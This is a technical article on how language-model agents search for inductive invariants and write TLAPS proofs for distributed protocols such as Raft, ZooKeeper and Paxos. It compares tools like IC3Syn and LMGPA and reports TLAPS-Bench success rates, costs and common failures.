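Starting from the candidate takes TLC a lot of computation, because it has to list the states that satisfy the candidate. It builds every combination of values of the right type, then discards those that violate the other clauses. Lamport gives the example of the bakery algorithm, which lets processes take turns. With three processes and numbers from 0 to 4, there are about 16 trillion combinations, far too many for TLC, though an ordinary check of the same model takes ten minutes on a laptop.

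Lamport avoids this by starting from a random sample of states, and a few dozen are often enough. On a specification of Paxos, with a model too large for ordinary checking, 6 of 10 tries found an error in the invariant in about 17 minutes. On a more abstract version, every try found one within seconds. Lamport says he doesn't know why the method works so well, and warns that finding no error proves nothing. He suggests planting an error in the invariant and checking that TLC finds it.

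Apalache is often faster than TLC. *TLA+ model checking made symbolic* (2019), a blog post about the Apalache paper, reports that TLC took almost three hours to check an inductive invariant on a two-phase commit model, while Apalache took four seconds. Apalache also took only seconds to find errors deliberately added to the invariants or models, while TLC sometimes hit a 23-hour limit. Both tools did poorly on protocols like Paxos.

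### Two attempts at ZooKeeper

The choice of invariant can determine whether a proof is feasible. One of the ZooKeeper models in TLAPS-Bench follows the implementation closely. Its 1,840 lines include message queues, snapshots and several ways to bring a server's log up to date. Two of its nine properties concern leadership. One requires that each epoch, ZooKeeper's equivalent of a term, have at most one active leader. The other requires that leaders recorded at different times in the same epoch be the same server.

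GPT-5.6 Terra described the system in detail, with invariants about where transactions came from, what was in the queues and how far synchronization had progressed. It ran out of its token budget after roughly 13,000 lines of intermediate proofs, without proving either property.

Astra proved both. Its main invariant leaves out most of the machinery and treats both recorded votes and certain acknowledgements still in transit as claims that some server supports some leader. Astra then shows that each action preserves these claims. Most of the synchronization and broadcast code doesn't affect who supports whom, so one argument can cover those actions. The idea is much like the ballots in the Raft proof. Over three runs on all nine properties, Astra produced about 0.37 million output tokens and Terra about 6 million.

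This is not a controlled comparison, since Terra is a weaker model on most of the benchmark. Astra's success also looks somewhat fragile, because it came only at the highest reasoning effort. Astra proved only one of the two leadership properties on the simpler ZooKeeper model, which leaves out much of the implementation. The compact approach is also not always better. On the hash table OpenAddressing, Astra had a working invariant only for configurations without collisions and stopped after proving two of the five properties, while GPT-6.1 Sol kept strengthening its invariants until it had proved all five.

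### Search before language models

Researchers were trying to automate the search before language models existed, and many began by restricting the logic. *Paxos Made EPR* (Padon, Losa and colleagues, 2017) explains that in a rich language, checking whether an invariant is inductive is undecidable, so a solver may fail even on a correct one. The IronFleet team had found this to be a major hurdle. In EPR, a fragment of first-order logic, the solver always reaches an answer, but the protocol has to fit into the fragment, which excludes many common ways of writing TLA+.

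Several tools search for invariants in restricted logics of this kind. DistAI generates candidate formulas from simulated runs and weakens them until a solver accepts them. SWISS tries all formulas that fit a template. IC3PO relies on servers often being interchangeable, so it can generalize a fact about one server to all of them. Endive, described in *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference* (Schultz, Dardik and Tripakis, 2022), was the first to work directly on TLA+. It samples candidate clauses from a grammar, checks them with a model checker, and keeps those that exclude counterexamples to induction, but an expert has to supply the grammar's building blocks.

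*Scalable, Interpretable Distributed Protocol Verification by Inductive Proof Slicing* (Schultz, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) describes a later tool that works backwards from the safety property and records which clauses depend on which. It reports results on a large specification of Raft. When the search fails, the record narrows the failure to a small part of the proof, which a person can then repair.

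### IC3Syn

In May 2026 Cao, who had asked the question on the mailing list, presented IC3Syn with Wei and four other co-authors in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*. IC3Syn combines this kind of search with a language model. To show why they thought the combination necessary, they first describe an experiment in which they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a complete invariant for two-phase commit. In this protocol, a coordinator tells a group of nodes to commit if all vote yes and to abort otherwise. A model checker tested each answer and returned any counterexample.

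Claude ran out of time after 44 attempts. Each answer had between 13 and 26 clauses, many of them correct, but usually at least one was false. A typical false clause was that the coordinator sends an abort signal only if some node has not voted yes, which is wrong because a node can vote yes and then crash. When a long list of clauses fails, the counterexample doesn't show whether the broken clause is false, or true but in need of another clause to support it, so Claude went back and forth between variants.

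IC3Syn asks for less at a time. It follows IC3, an algorithm that Aaron Bradley published in 2011 and that became influential in hardware verification. IC3 maintains a series of frames, each of them a set of states. Frame 0 contains the initial states, and frame k must contain at least every state that the system can reach in k steps. Later frames start out as the safety property alone and become stricter as the algorithm adds clauses. IC3Syn proceeds like this:

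1. Apalache searches the last frame for a bad state, one from which a single step violates the property.
2. Apalache then looks for a predecessor of that state in the frame before, and repeats this for each predecessor it finds. If the trail leads back to frame 0, the protocol really is unsafe. Otherwise it ends at a state with no predecessor in the frame before.
3. The controller, an ordinary program, tries to exclude this state with clauses it already has. If none works, the language model gets the specification, the bad states found so far and a record of which earlier clauses held or failed. It replies with 10 to 15 new clauses.
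4. TLC discards clauses that are false in some reachable state of a small instance, and ranks the others by how many bad states they exclude. Apalache admits a clause to a frame only if the initial states satisfy it and steps from the previous frame preserve it.
5. When the last frame has no bad states left, the controller adds a new frame and copies forward each clause that a step preserves. If two neighbouring frames turn out to be identical, the search is over.

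The stopping rule works because a step from any frame leads into the next one. If two consecutive frames are identical, no step leaves the frame, so it is an inductive invariant.

The original IC3 derives the clauses in step 3 mechanically, from variables that are either true or false. This method has no obvious equivalent for sets and statements about all servers, so IC3Syn uses the language model for this step. If the model finds nothing useful, the controller can still exclude the bad states by listing them. The search then terminates on the small instance, but such a list is unlikely to help with a larger one.

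On two-phase commit, the first bad state has an abort signal for only one node and no record of a reason to abort. Claude proposed the clause that the coordinator sends the signal to all nodes or to none, and the controller accepted it. The whole search took 171 seconds and two calls to Claude, and produced eight clauses in addition to the safety property.

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on 29 protocols, with a limit of ten minutes for most and two hours for the hardest two:

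| Method | Protocols solved |
|---|---|
| IC3Syn with Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 29 |
| IC3Syn with Gemini 3 Flash | 27 of 29 |
| IC3PO | 26 of 29 |
| Endive | 24 of 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 23 of 29 |
| SWISS | 17 of 29 |
| DistAI | 13 of 29 |

The best evidence for the method is that IC3Syn with Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model than Claude, solved four of the six protocols on which Claude alone ran out of time. On easy protocols, the frames mostly add overhead, and Claude alone was faster than IC3Syn in 19 of the 23 cases it solved. IC3PO was faster still on many protocols, taking two seconds on two-phase commit, but it and the other tools that don't read TLA+ worked on versions written in their own input languages.

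"Claude alone" also means a model that answers prompts in a loop, rather than an agent that can choose its own tests. Cao and colleagues tried to build an agent version, but it was slow and tended to stop early. They thought the proof agents of the time could not find invariants. That view was out of date by November 2026, when agents in TLAPS-Bench were proving Paxos and two-phase commit without being given an invariant.

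The hardest of the 29 protocols is MongoLoglessDynamicRaft (MLDR), a variant of Raft from MongoDB that can change its set of servers while running. The property is again that each term has at most one leader, but counting votes, as in the five-server example, no longer proves it, because majorities of different configurations may not overlap. For example, a and b are a majority of {a, b, c}, and c, d and e are a majority of {a, b, c, d, e}, but they share no server. The invariant therefore has to rule out elections under outdated configurations. One clause IC3Syn found requires that, for any two servers s and t, every majority of s's configuration contains a server whose term is at least t's or whose configuration is newer than s's.

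IC3Syn found an invariant for MLDR in 75 minutes, and the other four tools all failed. The abstract is wrong to add that none of them reports a solution, because Schultz, Dardik and Tripakis reported in 2022 that Endive had found an invariant for MLDR. When Cao and colleagues ran Endive, it failed even with 38 hand-made building blocks, and they concluded that the earlier success had depended on expert knowledge in choosing the blocks. That supports their case for automation, but because of the 2022 result, Claude may have seen a published invariant for MLDR in training.

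IC3Syn runs all its checks on small instances, so the invariant it outputs still has to be proved for clusters of any size. A TLAPS proof did this for each of the 29 protocols. Language-model agents wrote most of these proofs in a separate process that is not yet part of IC3Syn. For MLDR, a program first removed clauses one at a time, using Apalache to check that the remaining invariant was still inductive, which cut the 15 additional clauses to seven. An agent then followed fixed rules to outline the proof, with a separate part for each clause and action, and OpenAI's Codex worked through the unproved parts. The finished proof has more than 3,000 lines. People intervened occasionally but wrote none of them.

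## Breaking the proof into steps that automated provers can discharge

Once an agent has a candidate invariant, most of the remaining work is proving the second of the three conditions, `Inv /\ Next => Inv'`. An automated prover can sometimes prove this formula in one step for a small protocol, but not for Raft, even when the model is heavily simplified. In such cases, the agent has to break the formula into smaller claims that a prover can discharge (that is, prove) within seconds, and show that together they imply the whole formula.

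### How a TLAPS proof is organized

*Verifying Safety Properties With the TLA+ Proof System* (Chaudhuri, Doligez and colleagues, 2010) describes the system's proof language as declarative. A proof states a series of claims and the facts that each one follows from, and leaves the provers to derive them.

The claims form a tree. A label such as `<2>3` gives the step's level (2) and its name within that level (3). A step has either a `BY` clause, which lists the facts that justify it, or a proof of its own one level down. Each level ends with `QED`, which stands for the goal of that level.

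The example below, from the end of Astra's proof for etcd Raft, derives `LeaderUniqueness` from the ballot invariant in the previous section. It omits the solver settings, renames the lemma and its two servers, and adds comments, which start with `\*`.

```
LEMMA UniqueLeader == AgElectionInv => LeaderUniqueness
<1>1. ASSUME AgElectionInv,
             NEW s \in Server, NEW t \in Server,
             state[s] = Leader, state[t] = Leader,
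             currentTerm[s] = currentTerm[t]
      PROVE  s = t
  \* Both leaders have votes from a majority.
  <2>1. /\ votesGranted[s] \in Quorum(InitServer)
        /\ votesGranted[t] \in Quorum(InitServer)
    BY <1>1 DEF AgElectionInv, AgBasic
  \* The majorities overlap, so take a shared voter v.
  <2>2. PICK v \in InitServer :
          v \in votesGranted[s] /\ v \in votesGranted[t]
    BY <2>1, AgQuorumIntersection, FiniteServers
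  \* Both of v's votes are in the set of ballots.
  <2>3. /\ <<v, currentTerm[s], s>> \in AgBallots
        /\ <<v, currentTerm[t], t>> \in AgBallots
    BY <1>1, <2>2 DEF AgBallots, AgGranted, AgActive
  \* One voter, one term, so one candidate: s = t.
  <2>4. QED
    BY <1>1, <2>3 DEF AgElectionInv, AgAgreement
<1>2. QED
  BY <1>1 DEF LeaderUniqueness
```

Step `<1>1` is the claim that if two arbitrary servers lead in the same term, they are the same server. Inside the proof of this step, the label `<1>1` refers only to the claim's assumptions, so the steps there can cite it without circularity. After that proof is finished, as in `<1>2`, the label refers to the whole claim.

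Each `BY` clause here produces one proof obligation. The one at `<2>4` reduces to showing that s equals t from two facts. Any two ballots in `AgBallots` with the same voter and term have the same candidate, and `AgBallots` contains a ballot from v for s and another from v for t in the same term. An SMT solver can prove this almost instantly.

The obligation is this simple because the `DEF` clause in `<2>4` omits `AgBallots`. TLAPS doesn't expand a defined name unless the proof cites its definition. The definition of `AgBallots` is long, covering pending messages, sent messages and the vote sets of active servers, but in `<2>4` the prover treats `AgBallots` as just the name of some set. Only `<2>3` needs the definition, because it states that two particular votes are in the set.

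TLAPS translates each obligation into the languages of its backend provers (Jael K., Tom R. and Tomer L., *TLAPS Tutorial*, 2014). By default it tries Z3 for five seconds, then Zenon for ten, then Isabelle for thirty. Stephan Merz told a user on the TLA+ mailing list that users normally don't need to care which prover succeeds. Writing `BY SMT` records that an SMT solver succeeded and avoids pointless calls to the other provers.

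Claims about whole behaviours are an exception, because they need a temporal prover, LS4. Cheng and colleagues print a proof by GPT-6.1 Sol that shows how the provers work together. It proves a liveness property of FLASH, a protocol that keeps processors' cached copies of memory consistent. The property is that a pending write-back message is eventually delivered. An SMT solver proves that the delivery action is possible whenever the message is pending, and that taking the action delivers it. Isabelle extracts from the specification the assumption that an action which stays possible eventually happens. LS4 then combines these facts with one about types, without using the action's definition.

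An agent has to establish supporting facts before it calls the prover. For a liveness target about processors updating their cached memory addresses, GPT-6 Astra submitted a single call to the temporal prover, with only the definitions of the specification and the target. The prover rejected it in under a second. The call included no facts about loops finishing or locks being released, and the proof consists mainly of establishing those facts.

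### Why a true claim can fail

Often a step fails because the proof has left something out. If `AgActive` were missing from the `DEF` clause of `<2>3`, the prover couldn't deduce that a leader counts as an active server, so it couldn't show that the leader's votes are in the set of ballots. The step would fail even though the claim is true and the argument is correct.

A prover can also have all the facts it needs but fail to find the derivation in time. It can apply a fact about all servers or all log entries to many terms, most of them useless. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which a language model proposed proving a theorem about sums of two cubes from its contrapositive. The step was valid, because "if A then B" and "if not B then not A" mean the same thing, but TLAPS couldn't verify it within the default time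 limits.

The translation into the provers' languages also has gaps. In Claude's proof about Raft, described below, the prover had shown that two pairs had equal first components and equal second components, but it couldn't derive that the pairs were equal. Claude had to add steps saying that each pair consists of its two components. *Proving temporal property in TLAPS*, a mailing-list thread, describes another case, which the reply attributes to TLAPS itself. The range of a "for all" depended on the state, and the theorem was true because the length of a sequence never changes. TLAPS couldn't use that fact even when the proof stated it.

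At first, these failures all look much the same as a false claim, because in each case the prover doesn't succeed. A small obligation is therefore useful even when the prover fails on it, because there are fewer places to look for the cause.

### The agent's loop

TILAPIA, the harness that runs TLAPS-Bench, puts each agent in a container with the task files, TLAPS, the model checkers TLC and Apalache, and libraries of proved theorems about topics such as finite sets and sequences. The agent has no web search. All the targets for one specification share a file, so a lemma proved for one target can help with the next.

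The agent edits its part of the file, runs a quick syntax check, and then runs the full check, which is also used to grade the final submission. The full check reports whether the proof of each target and helper lemma succeeded, failed or ran out of time. TLAPS itself can also show the obligation that failed, with the facts available to the prover and the goal it couldn't prove.

The agent's next step depends on what is wrong with the obligation. If a fact is missing, the agent can cite it or unfold a definition. If the claim is doubtful, a model checker may find a counterexample, in which case the invariant needs changing. If the claim seems right but too large, the agent should split it and run the check again.

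Many splits are routine and don't really need a language model. A step in `Next` is always one of the protocol's actions, so `Inv /\ Next => Inv'` splits into one claim per action, and `QED` only has to combine them. The invariant is a list of clauses, so each claim splits again into one per clause. Six actions and twelve clauses give 72 claims. Most are easy, because most actions don't change the variables in most clauses. *Extensible Proof Decomposition Rules for TLAPS* (Petrauskas, 2026) proposes having TLAPS generate steps like these itself, and uses the split by action as an example.

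The agent needs to break up the proofs of the remaining claims, where the action changes something the clause is about. To do this, it has to find intermediate facts, such as "the majorities overlap, so take a shared voter". If no such fact follows from the invariant, the agent has to go back to searching for a better invariant.

TILAPIA's instructions are mostly procedural. The agent must keep working until the full check passes, wait for a running check instead of starting another, and not mistake "not started" for "failed", since it only means that time ran out before the checker reached that theorem. The instructions also limit the SMT solver's effort on each obligation, using the solver's own units of work rather than seconds so that the result doesn't depend on how busy the machine is. Checking the whole file is limited to an hour, which Cheng and colleagues found to be enough for properly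 decomposed proofs.

The agent also gets two short guides. One explains how to test an invariant, as described in the previous section. The other deals with a translation problem that arises when a proof imports a module under a name such as `I`. An operator `Pos` can then appear as both `Pos` and `I!Pos`. TLAPS treats these as unrelated symbols even though they mean the same thing, so a library theorem about one doesn't help with the other. The guide's solution is to prove first that the two are equal, then cite that fact along with the theorem. Without this advice, an agent could waste a lot of time splitting the claim into smaller steps when its size isn't the problem.

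### LMGPA

Before agents could run this loop by themselves, researchers built it around the language model. In *Retrieval-Augmented TLAPS Proof Generation with Large Language Models* (January 2025), Zhou had a model break a claim into smaller ones and then write a proof for each, using similar verified proofs as examples. In a case study of a majority-vote algorithm, the system proved claims of intermediate difficulty but not the harder theorems.

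Its successor, LMGPA, appeared in December 2025 and at the International Symposium on Formal Methods in 2026. Here the language model no longer writes proofs at all. Given a claim, the system works as follows:

1. An ordinary program finds the definitions that the claim depends on and asks TLAPS to prove it with those unfolded. If that works, the claim is done.
2. Otherwise the language model proposes sub-claims, each a list of assumptions and one goal. The program turns them into TLA+.
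3. TLAPS checks that the sub-claims together imply the original claim. At this point none of them has a proof. If the check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to four attempts in total.
4. The system treats each sub-claim in the same way, starting from the first step. If any of them fails, the whole attempt fails.

The third step works because TLAPS can check a `QED` before the steps it cites have proofs, so a bad split fails before any work goes into its parts. But the check shows only that the sub-claims would be enough to prove the goal, not that they are true or any easier to prove. A false sub-claim can pass because anything follows from a contradiction. A sub-claim that restates the goal can also pass, as the contrapositive above would have if TLAPS had been able to verify it.

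Zhou and Tripakis tested six language models on 119 theorems, 93 of which are mathematical exercises. Each of the other 26 states that a given protocol invariant is inductive. The system has to prove this but doesn't have to find the invariant. The ranges in the table cover the six models.

| Method | Protocol theorems proved (of 26) | Mathematical theorems proved (of 93) |
|---|---|---|
| TLAPS with no help | 0 | 41 |
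| TLAPS with definitions unfolded automatically | 10 | 46 |
| Language model writes the whole proof | 0 to 4 | 0 to 27 |
| LMGPA | 10 to 13 | 50 to 55 |

LMGPA is clearly much better than asking for a whole proof. But the second row is the more important comparison, because it is LMGPA's own first step. On protocols, the language model added at most three theorems to what the ordinary program had already proved, and Gemini 2.0 Flash added none. The paper's claim that LMGPA consistently outperforms the baselines is a bit generous. If we count a theorem as proved when either automatic unfolding or a whole proof from the same model succeeds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proves 63 theorems, compared with 61 using LMGPA. GPT-5 proves 65 both ways.

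Much of LMGPA's advantage over writing whole proofs comes from making fewer syntax errors. When models wrote whole proofs, 0.2% to 20% of their attempts were valid TLA+, depending on the model, compared with 64% to 87% for LMGPA's sub-claims. Cheng and colleagues found that Astra and Sol rarely make basic syntax errors, so this advantage matters less now. Unlike LMGPA, an agent can also abandon a split that isn't producing a proof, test a claim with a model checker, or change the invariant.

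### Twelve lemmas about Raft

In April 2026 Will Schultz, one of the researchers behind the Endive tool, tried this with an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6. The blog post *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs* describes the experiment. Schultz gave Claude an abstract model of Raft, a candidate invariant made up of twelve lemmas, and basic instructions for running TLAPS. He asked it to prove the lemmas one at a time and write a report on each.

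The model is much simpler than the etcd one. It has six actions, and a server gets log entries by copying them directly from another server. The invariant came from Schultz's earlier research. *Verification of Distributed Protocols by Inductive Proof Decomposition* (2026), part of that research, describes a method in which people develop an invariant while a solver supplies counterexamples to induction. TLAPS couldn't verify the invariant automatically.

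Claude proved the inductive step for all twelve lemmas, and the file grew from 296 lines to about 1,720. Schultz writes that each lemma took at most about 30 to 40 minutes of agent time, with little or no human intervention. In Schultz's experience, such work used to take a very capable master's or PhD student months at least.

| Lemma | Obligations, all proved | Agent time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
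| OnePrimaryPerTerm | 139 | about 8 min | 8 |
| PrimaryHasOwnEntries | 182 | about 10 min | 4 |
| LogMatching | 21 | about 4 min | 2 |
| PrimaryTermGTELogTerm | 95 | about 15 min | 9 |
| QuorumsSafeAtTerms | 132 | not given | 6 |
| UniformLogEntries | 640 | not given | not given |
| TermsMonotonic | 227 | about 8 min | 6 |
| LogEntryImpliesSafeAtTerm | 20 | not given | not given |
| LeaderCompleteness | 418 | not given | not given |
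| LaterLogsHaveEarlierCommitted | 422 | not given | not given |
| CommittedEntryIsOnQuorum | 125 | not given | not given |
| StateMachineSafety | 138 | about 5 min | 3 |

"Primary" means leader, and "GTE" means greater than or equal. The obligations add up to 2,559. The post gives neither times nor attempts for the three lemmas with the most obligations, so we can't use the table to check the 30-to-40-minute figure for them. The six times the post does give are all 15 minutes or less.

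The number of obligations is also a poor measure of difficulty. *THEOREM L_8*, Claude's report on LogEntryImpliesSafeAtTerm, shows a proof of about 15 lines. The proof has one step for each of the six actions, and an SMT solver can prove each step after unfolding the right definitions. The lemma is that every log entry has the backing of a quorum at the entry's term. Only the action in which a leader appends a new entry needs another lemma. The other actions copy entries, delete them or leave the logs unchanged. TLAPS counts 20 obligations for this proof because, besides the six steps, it includes seven trivial obligations for the model's assumptions and seven that combine the cases.

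StateMachineSafety needs more thought. It says that no two different entries are ever committed at the same position in the log. According to *THEOREM L_12*, the report on this lemma, five of the six actions again take one step each. The action that commits an entry takes up about 90 of the proof's 105 lines. Claude compares two committed entries at the same position and considers four cases:

- Both entries were committed before this step. They are equal because the lemma held before the step.
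- Both are new. They are equal because the step commits only one entry.
- The first is old and the second is new. A quorum stores the old entry, by CommittedEntryIsOnQuorum, and another quorum stores the new one. Some server is in both quorums, and since its log has only one entry at that position, the two are equal.
- The first is new and the second is old, which is the same argument with the roles swapped.

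The third case takes 20 steps, seven of which establish that the two quorums overlap. The set of servers is finite and both quorums are subsets of it, so they are finite too, and their sizes are natural numbers. Each size is more than half the number of servers, so the two sizes add up to more than the number of servers, and the quorums share a member. A paper proof would replace these seven steps with "any two majorities intersect" and the whole fourth case with "by symmetry", but Claude writes out the 20 steps again for the fourth case.

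This is impressive, and people find such work tedious, but Schultz had supplied the hardest part, the invariant, and had also divided the problem into lemmas. The lemma statements also list the clauses that each lemma depends on. The statement of StateMachineSafety, for instance, assumes only CommittedEntryIsOnQuorum, StateMachineSafety itself and the types of the variables. The provers would have had much more to search through if they had been given the whole invariant as an assumption. Schultz's earlier tools record dependencies like these, so Claude may not have had to work them out.

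Schultz also points out that Raft is among the most studied protocols, is widely explained online, and has earlier machine-checked proofs, though not in TLA+. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (Schultz, Dardik and Tripakis, 2021) does give a TLA+ proof for a close relative, MongoDB's version of Raft with a changing set of servers. It uses TLAPS to prove leader completeness and state machine safety. Claude may have seen this proof in training, but it would still have had to adapt the argument to a different model, which Schultz thinks would be far from trivial even for an experienced engineer.

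The last row of Schultz's table, omitted above, is `Init => IndGlobal`, the condition that every initial state satisfies the invariant. Its entry is "N/A", and the post doesn't explain why. The table also has no row for the claim that the variables keep their types, though the lemmas rely on it. Both are usually easy to prove compared with the rest, but a theorem of the form `Spec => []P` needs them. Every step can preserve an invariant that is false at the start, so the twelve inductive steps documented in the post don't prove safety on their own.

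### Cahill's serializable snapshot isolation

In TLAPS-Bench, the agent has to divide up the problem itself. Cahill's protocol shows how much difference that can make. Databases use it to make snapshot isolation serializable, which means that the outcome of concurrent transactions always matches the outcome of running them one at a time in some order. Under snapshot isolation alone, each transaction reads from its own snapshot, so two transactions can each read a value that the other is about to change, and the outcome may not match any such order. The protocol prevents this by keeping conflict flags on transactions and aborting some of them.

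GPT-6 Astra had a good plan for the proof. An arrow goes from one transaction to another if the first has to come earlier in the order, and a suitable order exists as long as the arrows never form a cycle. Astra defined a ranking that, under certain conditions on the transactions' order and conflict flags, increases along every arrow. Following a cycle would then lead back to the first transaction with a higher rank than it started with, which is impossible. Astra added these conditions to the invariant from the previous section, whose proof was missing only the inductive step.

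In the simplified version that Cheng and colleagues print, the whole of this step is

```
<1>2. CSInvariant /\ Next => CSInvariant'
  BY SMTT("r5") DEF CSInvariant, Next
```

where `SMTT("r5")` calls an SMT solver with a small work budget. This is the hardest part of the proof. When a transaction commits, for example, other transactions may have to abort, while the history, locks and conflict flags all change. The proof has to show that after all this the conditions for the ranking still hold. Astra handed everything to the solver as one obligation, and when the solver failed, it repeatedly submitted the same obligation again.

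More solver time probably wouldn't have helped. `DEF` unfolds `CSInvariant` into its clauses and `Next` into its actions, but it doesn't unfold the definitions of those clauses and actions. Unless the full file makes those definitions available some other way, the solver gets only their names, and no solver can prove the step from names alone. Unfolding everything at once would instead produce an enormous formula.

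The obvious next step was to split the proof by action and then by clause, the routine split that Claude used for Raft. Most of the pieces would probably have been easy to prove, and any that failed would have shown where the argument was incomplete or the invariant was wrong. Astra had tested the invariant only on runs from `Init`, so we don't know whether Astra needed only a good decomposition to complete the proof or needed a different invariant.

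Splitting a claim doesn't always help. For Wildfire, a cache-coherence protocol, the goal was to show that the protocol refines an abstract model of memory. Sol divided the proof into runs with memory requests and runs without any. The case without requests passed, but the case with requests contained all the difficulty and was no simpler than the original claim.

Still, Astra's mistake on Cahill's protocol was common. Cheng and colleagues count 537 failed attempts in which an agent handed an entire target to the automated provers, often after its own proof had stalled. Astra hadn't run out of tokens. At its highest reasoning effort, it used about 146,000 output tokens on the protocol over three runs, each with a limit of two million. GPT-5.6 Terra used almost all of the six million tokens allowed across three runs and didn't find a proof either.

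## Success rates, costs and common failures

A single proof, like Astra's for etcd Raft, doesn't show how often agents succeed or what a success costs. Two projects published in autumn 2026 give figures. TLAPS-Bench tests agents on hard theorems in TLA+. TLA-Verus took thousands of theorems from public code repositories and translated them for a different verifier.

### How TLAPS-Bench counts

The benchmark has 265 targets from 95 specifications, but Cheng and colleagues evaluated agents on only 70 targets, from 12 specifications. They retired the other 195, mostly because agents had already proved them. The remaining targets are hard, so the scores are much lower than they would be on the full set.

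An agent attempts each target in three separate runs, and the target counts as proved if any run succeeds. In each run, the agent can produce up to two million output tokens per specification, including its reasoning.

All the published scores are for four GPT models, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex at three levels of reasoning effort. TILAPIA also supports Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor, but the paper has no results for other companies' models. The evidence about Claude and TLAPS is more anecdotal. It includes Schultz's twelve Raft lemmas and Demirbas's remark that he was astonished to see Claude write TLAPS proofs in the summer of 2026.

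### Scores and costs

| Model | Effort | Proved (of 70) | Total cost | Cost per proved target | Agent time | Proof lines per proved target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | max | 31 | $329 | $10.61 | 99 hours | 504 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | high | 24 | $135 | $5.61 | 45 hours | 249 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low | 25 | $98 | $3.91 | 30 hours | 353 |
| GPT-6 Astra | max | 30 | $1,086 | $36.21 | 67 hours | 458 |
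| GPT-6 Astra | high | 24 | $487 | $20.27 | 26 hours | 229 |
| GPT-6 Astra | low | 24 | $373 | $15.56 | 21 hours | 299 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | max | 15 | $5,602 | $373.48 | 875 hours | 1,030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | max | 7 | $31 | $4.44 | 88 hours | 1,642 |

Terra and Luna proved nothing at high or low effort. The cost per proved target is the cost of all three runs, including failures, divided by the number of targets proved. It covers only language model use, not preparing the specifications or reading the results.

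The difference between 31 and 30 targets means very little, especially since targets from the same specification often share an invariant. However, Astra cost more than three times as much per proved target, although it used about half as many tokens as Sol at max effort.

Raising Sol's effort from low to max let it prove six more targets and cost $231 more, or about $39 per extra proof. More effort doesn't always cost more, though. Sol proved all 15 targets for FLASH, a cache-coherence protocol, at every effort level, but it made 1,400 requests costing $37 at low effort and only 691 requests costing $25 at high effort.

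Terra's results suggest that persistence can be wasteful. On seven of the 12 specifications, it used nearly all of its token allowance. Sol, at low effort, proved all 15 of Terra's targets and ten more for $98.

Three low-effort runs with Sol cost about $1.40 per target attempted, so it makes sense to check whether a target is easy this way before planning anything more elaborate.

### Results by protocol

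The table gives the number of targets proved at max effort.

| Specification | Lines | Targets | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLASH | 623 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| OpenAddressing | 356 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| PirateShip | 586 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| etcd Raft | 601 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Ivy TLB | 361 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| CCF Raft | 1,144 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| HashiCorp Raft | 656 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| ZooKeeper implementation | 1,840 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
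| ZooKeeper protocol | 994 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Cahill's snapshot isolation | 407 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MongoDB transactions | 724 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wildfire | 1,251 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

FLASH has a large effect on the totals. Excluding FLASH, Sol proved 16 of 55 targets, or 29%, at about $18 each. The FLASH targets cost Sol about $2.50 each.

Sol and Astra also succeeded on somewhat different targets. Astra proved four that Sol didn't, three of them about ZooKeeper leadership, where it found a more compact invariant. Together the two models proved 35 of the 70 targets, and Terra and Luna proved no others. It is probably worth trying more than one model on a hard target.

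The length of a specification is a poor guide to its difficulty. Cahill's protocol takes up only 407 lines, but no model proved its one target. The kind of property is more informative, at least for the protocols that maintain a replicated log:

- **etcd Raft.** Sol and Astra proved leader uniqueness at every effort level. At max effort, Sol also proved log matching, which says that if two logs have the same entry at some position, they agree on everything before it. No model proved that committed logs are consistent with each other or that committed entries are durable.
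- **HashiCorp Raft.** The only success was a property about configurations. Even `ElectionSafety`, the Raft paper's name for the rule that a term has at most one leader, remains unproved.
- **PirateShip.** This consensus protocol is designed for hardware that is only mostly trusted. Agents proved that each view, its equivalent of a term, has at most one leader, but not that the committed data only ever grows.
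- **CCF Raft.** This is the version of Raft in Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework. Both models proved that committed logs only grow, but not that they agree. Sol spent $124 on this specification, more than a third of its total.

Agents are fairly good at proving that there is one leader, that variables keep their types and that counters don't go backwards. They usually fail to prove properties about what happens to committed data, which matters most to a database's users. Claude did prove `StateMachineSafety` for Raft in Schultz's experiment, but with a model of six actions and a ready-made invariant. For this kind of property, starting with an abstract model or giving the agent an invariant is probably better than starting with the full system. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes a separate effort to model and verify the etcd and HashiCorp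 libraries with AI.

Even the models tested could score higher than this. Sol and Astra always stopped before reaching the token limit, usually long before. On Wildfire, three runs of Sol at max effort used about 103,000 of the six million output tokens allowed and cost $2.78. A harness that made Sol continue might get more proofs. However, Terra used its full token allowance on both ZooKeeper models and proved none of the 18 targets.

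### What has become easy, and what is new

The 195 retired targets include many textbook algorithms, such as Lamport's bakery algorithm, Peterson's algorithm for mutual exclusion, two-phase commit, several versions of Paxos, and Byzantine Paxos. They also include a model of TCP and several ways to detect that a distributed computation has finished. Most of the specifications are under 250 lines.

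If agents had proved every retired target, the benchmark total would be 230 of 265, or 87%. The real figure is somewhat lower, because Cheng and colleagues write only that they retired most of these targets after agents had proved them.

Some of these algorithms also have published TLAPS proofs. The task files don't include them, but the models may have been trained on them. Success on Paxos is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model can prove a new protocol safe.

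The first-time proofs are better evidence. Cheng and colleagues list seven specifications, with 33 targets between them, that had no earlier proof of any kind:

| Specification | What it models | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| OSWALD | Write-ahead log | 3 |
| SlateDB | Write-ahead log | 4 |
| Walgit | Write-ahead log | 7 |
| Disruptor, one producer | Queue that passes data between threads | 2 |
| Disruptor, several producers | The same queue with several writers | 2 |
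| DiskStateQueue | Queue of states that TLC keeps on disk | 1 |
| BufferedRandomAccessFile | Buffered access to a file | 14 |

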